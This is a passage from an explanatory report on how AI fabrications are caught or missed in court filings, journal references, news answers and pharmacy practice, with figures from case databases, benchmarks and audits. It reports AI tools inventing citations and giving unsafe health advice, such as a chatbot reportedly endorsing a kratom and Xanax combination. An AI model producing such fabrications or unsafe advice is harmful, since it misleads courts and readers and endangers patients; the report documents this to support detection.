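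Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on fabrications in legal work. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

To be included in Charlotin's database, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing and must find or imply that a party relied on fabricated material. Charlotin makes some discretionary exceptions where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Inclusion doesn't always mean that the court imposed a sanction. Each entry lists the case, court and date, the kind of party who used AI, the tool (often just "Implied" or "Unidentified"), the type of error, the outcome and any monetary penalty.

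The database listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. In the United States, people representing themselves account for about 60% of the cases and lawyers for about 40%. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the law firms had 25 or fewer lawyers.

Quarterly case counts have been falling in 2026, which qualifies Liu and colleagues' finding that such filings were growing steadily. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, which is plausible given how rarely the strongest models now invent Thai statute sections.

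However, cases also enter the database late. Demir's October 2026 count of 2,203 matters includes 1,264 from that year and 939 from earlier years. Only about 712 of those 939 were in the database at the end of December 2025, so almost a quarter of the known decisions from before 2026 were added later. If even half that share of the third quarter's decisions is still missing, the real figure for the quarter is about 428, almost the same as for the second. The fourth-quarter figure is also recent, and it covers only part of the quarter. It will not be clear how much of the fall is real until some time in 2027.

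A fabrication gets into the database only if someone detects it, the court writes about it and the decision is published where Charlotin can find it. The UNSW Centre lists several reasons a fabrication may go unrecorded. Court staff, the judge or an opponent may raise the problem early enough for the parties to fix it before a hearing. The judge may leave it out of the final reasons because it didn't affect the result. Many Australian courts publish only selected decisions. In October 2025, the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced that it had referred a practitioner to the regulator for citing fake cases, but nothing about it had appeared in the official case records when the Centre wrote its report. The United States gives the public broad access to federal filings as well as decisions, which partly explains its large share of the database.

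One entry is an example of what courts don't detect. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented man without establishing whether his brief contained any fabrications. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, an automatic checker he had built, and it identified at least two.

Charlotin concludes, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The figure of 2,334 is very small next to the estimated 66 million cases that American state courts alone handle each year, but most of those never involve a brief with citations, and nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed in the rest.

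Other collections use different criteria for inclusion. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. When Lee, a barrister, first wrote about the subject in February 2025, he knew of two or three UK cases and expected better technology to make the problem insignificant. By October 2026, he had listed 100. Employment tribunals accounted for 24% of the entries, and 64% involved people or companies without outside lawyers.

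In December 2025, Charlotin, who was then adding five or six cases a day to the database, told Bloomberg Government that maintaining it was becoming too much. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that Congress should require the federal courts' administrative office to report all AI-related sanctions and fee awards. This would be a more dependable record than one researcher can maintain, but it would omit the many cases that end in a warning.

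### How a fake case got into Westlaw and Lexis

Judge Castel attached a copy of the invented Varghese opinion to his order in *Mata*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. When Westlaw and Lexis added the order to their legal databases, both included the full text of the fake opinion and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both companies removed the text within a few days and replaced it with an image.

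Westlaw and Lexis both now put a notice above decisions that discuss fabricated authorities. In its notice, Westlaw refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and tells readers that the citations are not the court's own. Lexis began introducing a new notice in June 2026, with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. Lexis also plans to take readers to the first suspect citation and tell them whether the problem is an invented citation, a false case name, a false quotation or a false holding. These labels could be very useful for counting errors by type.

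Neither company intends to link fabricated citations, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same volume and page number.

By 5 June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with its notice and Westlaw had 797. Researchers can find new decisions by searching for the notice's wording, as long as it stays the same. According to the library's account, Westlaw did change its wording, and this was noticed only because an automatic alert for the notice stopped working.

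The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. Only one other court has cited it since *Mata*, in a decision about the dangers of hallucinated cases.

### How well software can check citations

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton University, built a benchmark to test whether AI systems could do some of the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included nonexistent citations, mismatched case names, wrong page references, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They also added 300 statements of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study.

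Liu and colleagues then tested five models on 390 of these items. Before deciding which passages were wrong, each model could take up to 30 steps, such as searching the web or CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8.

Recall is the share of the real errors that a checker flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, so researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

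F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. The F1 formula then gives a precision of 0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550), or about 41%, matching the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. The last column below is calculated from recall and precision.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
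| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 329 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% | 160 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% | 206 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% | 301 |

GPT-5 found more of the errors than Claude Code but raised about six times as many false alarms. A law clerk who can look up a flagged case in a minute would probably prefer GPT-5, but a clerk's office that sent automatic warnings to litigants should prefer Claude Code, because a false accusation harms someone who has cited a real case.

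GPT-5 and Claude Code would both do worse on ordinary filings, where errors are presumably much rarer than in the benchmark. If there were a tenth as many errors and just as many false alarms, only about 6% of GPT-5's flags and about 24% of Claude Code's would be correct. Length is also a difficulty. Even on short excerpts, GPT-5 missed over a third of the errors it failed to catch, in the categories Liu and colleagues examined, because it ran out of steps. The longest brief in their collection has more than 1,000 citations.

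Some false alarms come from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, flagged 25.0%. Librarians face the same problem when a search finds nothing. A more complete database would reduce these false alarms more than a better model would.

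Even so, software is already good at recognising invented citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* summarises an earlier version of the results, in which GPT-5 found every nonexistent citation and 97.1% of the mismatched names. The model also found more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs. A court that screened every filing would find many mistakes like these, which have nothing to do with AI.

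Lawyers and litigants can use citation-checking tools before they file. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) describes free ones from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. If more filers use them, the number of court decisions about invented authorities will fall even if the models don't improve.

### When the fabrication is in the judge's order

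Judges have also issued orders containing fabricated authorities. These may have come from a party's brief that the judge trusted, or from AI tools used by the judge or court staff. A Northwestern University study found that over 60% of federal judges use AI tools in their judicial work, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*.

In Georgia, a trial court's order in a dispute between a husband and wife relied on fake cases. When the wife appealed, her husband's brief cited more fake cases. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* reports that the appeals court sent the matter back, partly because the fake cases prevented it from reviewing her petition properly. Judge Watkins, who wrote the decision, could only speculate that AI had prepared the brief.

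In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised two federal judges for faulty rulings involving AI hallucinations. Charlotin's database also has a January 2026 entry from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India that records four fabricated cases and lists a judge as the party who used AI. Sterne Kessler's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings and Orders*, a law firm's review of 2025, treats judges and their clerks as a separate category alongside plaintiffs, defendants and experts.

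Fabricated citations in a court order are more serious than those in a brief because an order binds the parties, and other courts may follow it. They may also be harder to catch. No other judge checks the order before it reaches the parties, so detection depends mostly on the losing side, which has to check the authorities and then pay for an appeal. A litigant without a lawyer may well assume that a judge's citations are real. Westlaw's standard notice would be wrong for such an order because it attributes the fabricated citations to a party or counsel.

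California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, according to Demir.

### Rules that require verification

The Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026, and filings must now include verification that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar requirement in its rule on lawyers' honesty towards courts, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use but decided against it.

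Lawyers who file invented cases break existing rules, as the fines since *Mata* show. A verification rule may still help by reminding people to check before they sign, particularly those without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. If a court asks for a separate signed statement, the clerk's office can also see whether it is missing, although staff can't tell whether it is true.

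The wording matters because the errors are changing. A lawyer could read Florida's rule as covering only whether a case exists and has the right name, volume and page. The Texas proposal also covers quotations and holdings, which take much longer to check. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such a filing could cite only real cases in the correct form and still misstate the law.

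## What journal and news editors catch and miss

A journal article has no opposing side with a reason to attack its citations. Several people handle a manuscript between submission and publication. Any of them could look up a reference, but each could easily assume someone else already has.

### Who checks references before publication

Authors are responsible for their references. Many first post the manuscript on a server such as arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) or bioRxiv (biology) as a preprint, a public version that has not been peer reviewed. Moderators, helped by software, decide whether it is suitable for the site.

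At a journal, the publisher's staff or software may screen the manuscript first. An editor then decides whether to send it to other researchers in the field for review. These reviewers assess the methods and the argument, and journals don't normally expect them to look up every reference. If the editor accepts the paper, production staff format the references and link them to the cited works where they can. A missing link doesn't necessarily delay publication, because many real works have no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles.

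Conferences, which publish much of computer science, allow less time for review than journals do. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes reviewers who must assess many papers on unfamiliar topics within a few weeks, and who risk having their own submissions rejected if they are late. Conferences also leave authors to correct their references, which an editor might do at a journal.

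Software now does some of the first screening. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in Nature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), reports that IOP Publishing runs submissions to all its own journals through a tool from the company Grounded AI that searches databases and the web for each cited work. Spokespeople for five larger publishers told Naddaf and Quill that their companies check references during screening and editing.

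### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of AI errors that get through. It covers 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science preprint server SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

Zhao and colleagues counted only one kind of fabrication, a reference whose title does not exist. Their software extracted each title and searched for it in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic work, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources, such as news articles and web pages, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. They used a small OpenAI model to remove the non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up the titles and searching again reduced this to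 1.54%.

In the last step, Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title. The second rule is lenient because an invented work passes once enough authors have copied the citation.

Some references still had no match, but that had also been true before ChatGPT. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier share as a baseline of ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases, and counted only the excess as fabricated. They used a regression to do this, but the basic idea is:

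fabricated references = N × (u − b)

N is the number of references in a given month, u is the share of them without a match, and b is the share without a match before AI text generators.

| Collection | Papers examined | References | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
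| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly estimates add up to 12,738. Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932, which they extrapolated by assuming that the trends continued through the last four months of the year. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers must have scaled up from their sample.

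### Why the estimate can't settle a single case

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now. Out of 100,000 references, 1,400 would now have no match. About 1,000 of those would be the usual mistakes and obscure works, and about 400 would be fabrications, but the calculation can't identify which ones. An unmatched reference picked at random would have a 29% chance of being fabricated, so an editor who rejected papers on this evidence alone would usually be wrong. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in a similar way, by comparing the number of deaths with the usual number for the season, without deciding whether heat killed any particular person.

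The estimate also assumes that the share of unmatched references would have stayed level without AI. Citing more obscure works, or slower indexing of new ones, would also have raised it. But the share had been stable for almost three years before it rose in all four collections, which store their references in different ways. Papers whose abstracts had more wording typical of AI also had more unmatched references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and fabrication was 0.44. AI is by far the most plausible cause of most of the increase.

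The method also misses fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue, but the listed authors were all prominent in the field and none had written the paper. A check on titles alone would accept this reference. Zhao and colleagues consider their total very likely to be too low, which seems right. Their count also stops at August 2025, before the strongest current models came out.

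Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The paper that Jessica Waite checked was therefore unusual. An editor who looks up only a few references will usually find nothing wrong.

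Author names may not help reviewers spot invented references either. When an invented reference credited a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references, so a reviewer who skims the list will see familiar names.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, roughly five times the rate in accepted ones. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still passed moderation.

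The 78.8% of fabricated references that got past arXiv's moderators mainly reflects how few manuscripts arXiv rejects. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists. They reject manuscripts for other reasons, and weak manuscripts also tend to have more invented references. By a rough calculation, rejecting manuscripts with only about 5% of all references would stop 21% of the fabrications if those manuscripts had five times the fabrication rate of accepted ones.

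Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references in the preprints remained after publication. Peer review and editing evidently don't remove many invented references from the papers that journals publish.

But this figure doesn't measure how well editors would find fabrications if they searched for them, because nobody had asked these editors and reviewers to search. The sample also leaves out rejected manuscripts, including any that an editor rejected because of their references. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack, and an editor should keep those. A fair test would be to plant known fabrications in manuscripts and ask editors to find them, much as Liu and colleagues did with software and legal briefs.

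A journal's standing makes only a limited difference to its fabrication rate. Rates were clearly higher in the least influential tenth of PubMed Central's journals and lower in the most influential tenth. Among the rest, they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### When editors look for fabrications

Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-leads the Review of International Political Economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs manuscripts through iThenticate, a plagiarism-detection program, which compares each reference with published bibliographies. Real works have usually been cited before, so an odd or partial match is suspicious. Johnston then checks those references by hand. She did not do this before 2025.

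Frontiers, a Swiss publisher, gives a much lower figure. Its head of research integrity, Elena Vicario, said that "around 5%" of manuscripts show potential problems with references. This counts everything the publisher's software flags, including references to retracted or irrelevant work, and Vicario added that some flags are mistaken. The share of manuscripts with a confirmed invented reference must therefore be below 5%, although the software may also miss some.

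Johnston's figure counts manuscripts she rejected after checking them by hand, so it is better evidence of fabrication than the Frontiers figure. But it covers only one month at one journal. Political economy may also be worse affected than most fields Frontiers publishes in, since Zhao and colleagues found particularly high rates in the social sciences.

The organisers of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, searched on a bigger scale. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions for the 2026 conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged reference. The organisers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed fabrications but declined to tell Nature how many there were.

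To find out what reaches print, Nature's reporters and Grounded AI took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn equally from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Software ranked them by risk, and the reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that apparently doesn't exist, 22 had only genuine references among those flagged as suspicious, and 13 remained unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 contain an invalid reference. The sample probably contains more than 65 such publications, because the software assigned some risk to a few hundred others that nobody checked.

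Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. The company sells the tool and the flags are unconfirmed, but the difference suggests that publishers catch many of them. This is compatible with the 85.3% from bioRxiv. A journal would produce roughly both results if it rejected nine out of ten manuscripts with fabrications but removed only about 15% of the invented references from those it accepted. Authors can send a rejected manuscript to another journal.

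### Nearly 300 papers in computational linguistics

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on computational linguistics. The papers contain about 742,000 references. They concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, because good databases exist for both. Their software flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar to it.

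They then manually checked all 2,950 papers with a flagged reference. They called a reference invented if they could find no such work, or if the closest real work differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and page numbers. They stopped checking a paper once they found an invented reference.

Of the 295 papers confirmed as affected, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half, 154, were from EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7% of all papers. Over 100 of those were in the conference's main programme or in Findings, its companion volume, so the problem was not confined to workshops. The real number is probably higher because the search covered only some of the references.

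The results also show how much an automatic flag is worth:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

If an organiser investigated only papers with four or more flags, about three quarters of those papers would be affected, but the organiser would find just 59 of the 295 affected papers. Investigating every flag would find all 295, but would mean checking nine unaffected papers for each affected one. *Testing Our Foundations* reports a similar problem in computing education, where only 30 of 464 suspicious references were confirmed as fabrications, in 14 papers.

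### After an editor finds one

Publishers disagree on how serious an invented reference is. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with invented references, whereas Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions don't depend on those references. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors may have copied the reference from a database that already contained it. Their caution makes sense for one bad reference in a list of 40, but copying from a database is an unlikely explanation for a dozen.

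Readers find some of the fabrications that editors miss. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the International Dental Journal had cited his work. Cabanac studies fabricated papers, so a citation from dentistry was odd. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it named Nature as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. He reported it in January on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference and that the team had used ChatGPT to find literature.

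This is one of the few cases with a named AI system and a public correction. The remedies that publishers described to Naddaf and Quill all apply to the manuscript or its authors, and none involves telling the company whose system invented the reference.

### Journalists grading AI answers

Newspaper stories have no reference lists for software to extract, so nobody can audit newspapers as Zhao and colleagues audited journals. Two newspapers published the invented summer reading list of 2025, but that case does not show how often editors stop a fabrication. The best evidence from journalists comes from a test in which they graded AI systems' answers to questions about the news.

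*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In the test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from what audiences search for, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their websites lifted the block for the test.

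271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. A problem was "significant" if it materially affected the answer on one of these criteria. A significant accuracy problem was one that could seriously mislead a reader.

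They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had them in less than 25%. The 31% includes answers that gave no source or cited a real page that didn't support the claim, so it is not a fabrication rate.

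Project teams at each broadcaster then checked the evidence for every significant problem that journalists had flagged. The report describes no similar check of answers the journalists had passed, so the process was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison between products fairer but doesn't remove that interest.

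The BBC had run a smaller version of the test by itself and published it in February 2025. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the larger project. Some of this improvement may come from easier questions. The larger project had to choose its questions further in advance, so they were less likely to concern developing stories, which the assistants struggle with.

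In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but searches up to December 2026 found no later round. In July 2026 the EBU was still basing its case for regulation on the October 2025 study, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study's answers came from systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, so the 45% should not be taken as a current figure.

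In a newer test, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its checks. American public radio and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran another test using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

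### Planned tests and chance encounters

The broadcasters knew how many answers they had collected, and which assistant had written each one, on what date and from what prompt. They graded every answer, good or bad, so they could calculate a failure rate and compare products. But an editor who happens to notice a fake reference usually can't tell which system produced it, and doesn't know how many correct references that system has supplied to other authors.

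Zhao and colleagues' audit covers real use and has a known total of references, but that total includes references that people found without AI. The audit can therefore estimate what share of published references are fabricated, but not how often any AI system fabricates them.

A planned test measures the rate of problems only for the questions it includes, so a different mix of questions could give a much higher or lower rate for the same assistants. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

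Such tests are also slow. The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October, by which time ChatGPT's free version had moved to a new model. Tests can also only find errors in areas that someone thought to test. A list of test questions would probably not have included a dental journal's reference to Cabanac's preprint.

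## What pharmacists see and what their error systems record

Pharmacists check whether a medicine suits a patient and seldom need to establish whether a source exists. An AI error may reach them as a question, a patient's mistaken belief or a prescription that looks ordinary. Many pharmacies, unlike libraries and journals, must report errors to an outside body. But the forms used in California and Ontario, which run two of the larger reporting systems, have no field for AI involvement.

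### How an AI error reaches a pharmacist

Spanish pharmacists say people ask them about conditions ChatGPT has "diagnosed", according to Redacción Médica's *Farmacéuticos alertan sobre ChatGPT* (2026). They warn of possible medication errors, drug interactions and delays in getting a real diagnosis. If a patient mentions the chatbot, the pharmacist has a chance to correct its advice, but a patient who simply asks for a product by name gives no sign of having used one.

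Doctors and nurses may also rely on an AI answer when they ask a pharmacist a question or order a drug. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for clinicians, claims that almost two thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that the tool made errors in dosing a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). It also answered a question about managing a miscarriage with research that didn't apply. A pharmacist who received an order for that heart medicine would see the dose but not where it came from. The study examined the tool's answers, so it can't show how many such orders pharmacists receive or stop.

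AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, can also put errors directly into a patient's record. Ontario's auditor general reported in 2026 on tests of 20 scribes that the province had approved for healthcare providers. Twelve recorded information incorrectly and nine invented information about the patient, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The errors included wrong names for prescription medicines. Will Falk, a consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better, Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports. That is a reasonable objection to using the figures as current failure rates.

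Wrong drug names have also turned up in British patients' records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* points out that in these cases the software garbled something a person had said. This isn't strictly fabrication, but it can do the same damage if the garbled word becomes the name of another drug.

### Checking a dose

A librarian can catch a made-up title by searching for it, but a similar search usually won't catch a wrong dose, because the drug is real and the number is believable. The pharmacist has to check the dose against a clinical reference and then judge whether it suits the patient. The right answer can differ between two people who ask the same question. Diane Calello, director of the New Jersey Poison Control Center, said that "a poisoning isn't a trivia question with a single answer" (Rutgers Health, *When a pregnant woman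 accidentally took the wrong medicine*).

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit that belongs to the patient safety organisation ECRI, collects reports of medication errors. Its 2024 safety bulletin *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a hospital pharmacist who received an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, at 50 mg by mouth once a day. The patient had no recorded history of cancer and had not seen an oncologist, so the pharmacist phoned the prescriber. The prescriber had wanted prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea. He had dictated the order to speech recognition software and selected the wrong medicine from the list it displayed.

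Any drug reference would have listed procarbazine. The pharmacist caught the error only because the drug didn't fit the patient's medical history, and a pharmacist without access to that history would have had much less reason to suspect a mistake.

Neither the pharmacist nor the hospital's medication safety pharmacist knew that the hospital had introduced speech recognition for orders. Without the phone call, anyone reporting the error would probably have blamed the prescriber alone. The case is only a partial model for AI errors, because the prescriber made the final selection and nobody knows which name he had dictated. ISMP advises hospitals to report such errors to the US Food and Drug Administration, to ISMP and to the software vendor. Reporting to the vendor is unusual, since the librarians and publishers in earlier cases told users and authors about a fabrication but not the company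 whose system produced it.

A wrong dose can go unnoticed if it looks plausible. The same bulletin describes a hospital patient whose transcribed note listed 80 units of insulin when the prescriber had meant 8. The patient moved to a rehabilitation facility and later died.

### When the harm comes first

Many people act on a chatbot's advice without consulting a pharmacist. A 60-year-old man in Washington state wanted to cut table salt (sodium chloride) out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. He then went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. A blood test seemed to show high chloride, but the bromide in his blood had distorted the result. His doctors consulted the medical literature and Poison Control, the US telephone service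 for poisonings, and concluded that he most likely had bromide poisoning (bromism).

The doctors never obtained his conversation with ChatGPT. The Free Press Journal's *US Man Suffers Life-Threatening Poisoning After Following ChatGPT Diet Advice* reports that when they asked ChatGPT the same question, its answer mentioned bromide without warning that it was unsafe for people. This supports the man's account but doesn't establish what ChatGPT had told him months earlier. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

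UVA Health's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* lists this case alongside the death of a 19-year-old in California who combined kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. According to UVA Health, ChatGPT had assured him that the combination would "smooth out" his high. Replacing table salt or taking kratom doesn't require a prescription, so a pharmacist wouldn't normally have a chance to intervene.

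The California Poison Control System has warned the public about asking chatbots whether an exposure is dangerous. Craig Smollin, one of its medical directors, says chatbots often begin with good advice but can give unsafe answers when a user keeps asking the same question, according to Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*. A clinician who checks a patient's account by asking the chatbot only once could therefore get a safe answer and wrongly conclude that the patient had misremembered.

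Poison centres also hear about chatbots that gave sensible advice. In the New Jersey case that Calello discussed, a pregnant woman who had taken the wrong medicine asked an AI platform what to do, and it told her to contact Poison Control. If a centre counted every call in which someone mentioned AI, it would count hers along with calls about harmful advice. To count errors, staff would also have to record what the chatbot advised and whether the advice was wrong.

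### What California collects

Community pharmacies in California must report to ISMP any medication error that occurs on or after 1 September 2025. They have 14 days from discovering the error, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Enforcement and Compounding Committee Report* (2026).

California's medication error reporting law covers errors that reach patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *ISMP tapped to create California medication error reporting protocol*). A pharmacist who spots a wrong drug name and phones the doctor before dispensing therefore doesn't have to report it. A pharmacist who talks a customer out of following a chatbot's advice doesn't have to report that either, because the pharmacy has made no error. The reporting system is thus much more likely to record AI errors that pharmacists miss than ones they catch.

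Between July and December 2025, 2,536 pharmacies sent 9,653 reports, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Semi-Annual Report* (2026). That is slightly under half of the pharmacies registered with the system. Almost a quarter of the reports concerned medicine for the wrong patient, and the pharmacies rated 93.6% of all events as harmless. Pharmacies reported another 8,911 events in the first three months of 2026, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026).

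ISMP's tables have no category for AI. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *California Medication Error Reporting (CAMER)* (2025) lists the form's fields, which include whether technology was involved, the stage at which the error occurred, contributing factors and a narrative description. A pharmacist could answer yes to the technology question after an AI scribe caused an error, but presumably also after a problem with a barcode scanner, and only the narrative could distinguish the two.

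The form is based on a federal template for community pharmacies, whose first version appeared in December 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) announced it in *Common Formats for Reporting on Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2016). According to AHRQ, the template also covers near misses and unsafe conditions, so California would not need a new system to collect errors that pharmacists intercept.

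An extra box for AI on the report form would help, but people sometimes tick the wrong box. Pharmacies classified six of the Californian reports as deaths, but when ISMP read the narratives, it found that none described a patient dying. In one, a pharmacy had sold a prescription to the wrong patient, who hadn't yet taken any of it. Two other events appeared to have been entered twice. Someone would need to read the narratives of AI reports just as carefully.

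Reports can lead to warnings for other pharmacies. After one pharmacy failed to prepare a bottle of the liquid antibiotic Firvanq properly and a patient suffered severe harm, the Board published an alert in its newsletter. ISMP also sends the Board regular summaries. Neither ISMP's report nor the Board's list of fields describes a way to notify the maker of faulty software.

Californian pharmacies must separately keep records of errors attributable at least partly to the pharmacy or its staff. Members of a Board committee recently discussed whether an annual report to the Board should omit errors by certain dispensing robots and counting machines, but couldn't agree. Those machines are inside the pharmacy, so errors by a doctor's AI scribe or a patient's chatbot are even further from what these records are meant to cover.

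### What Ontario collects

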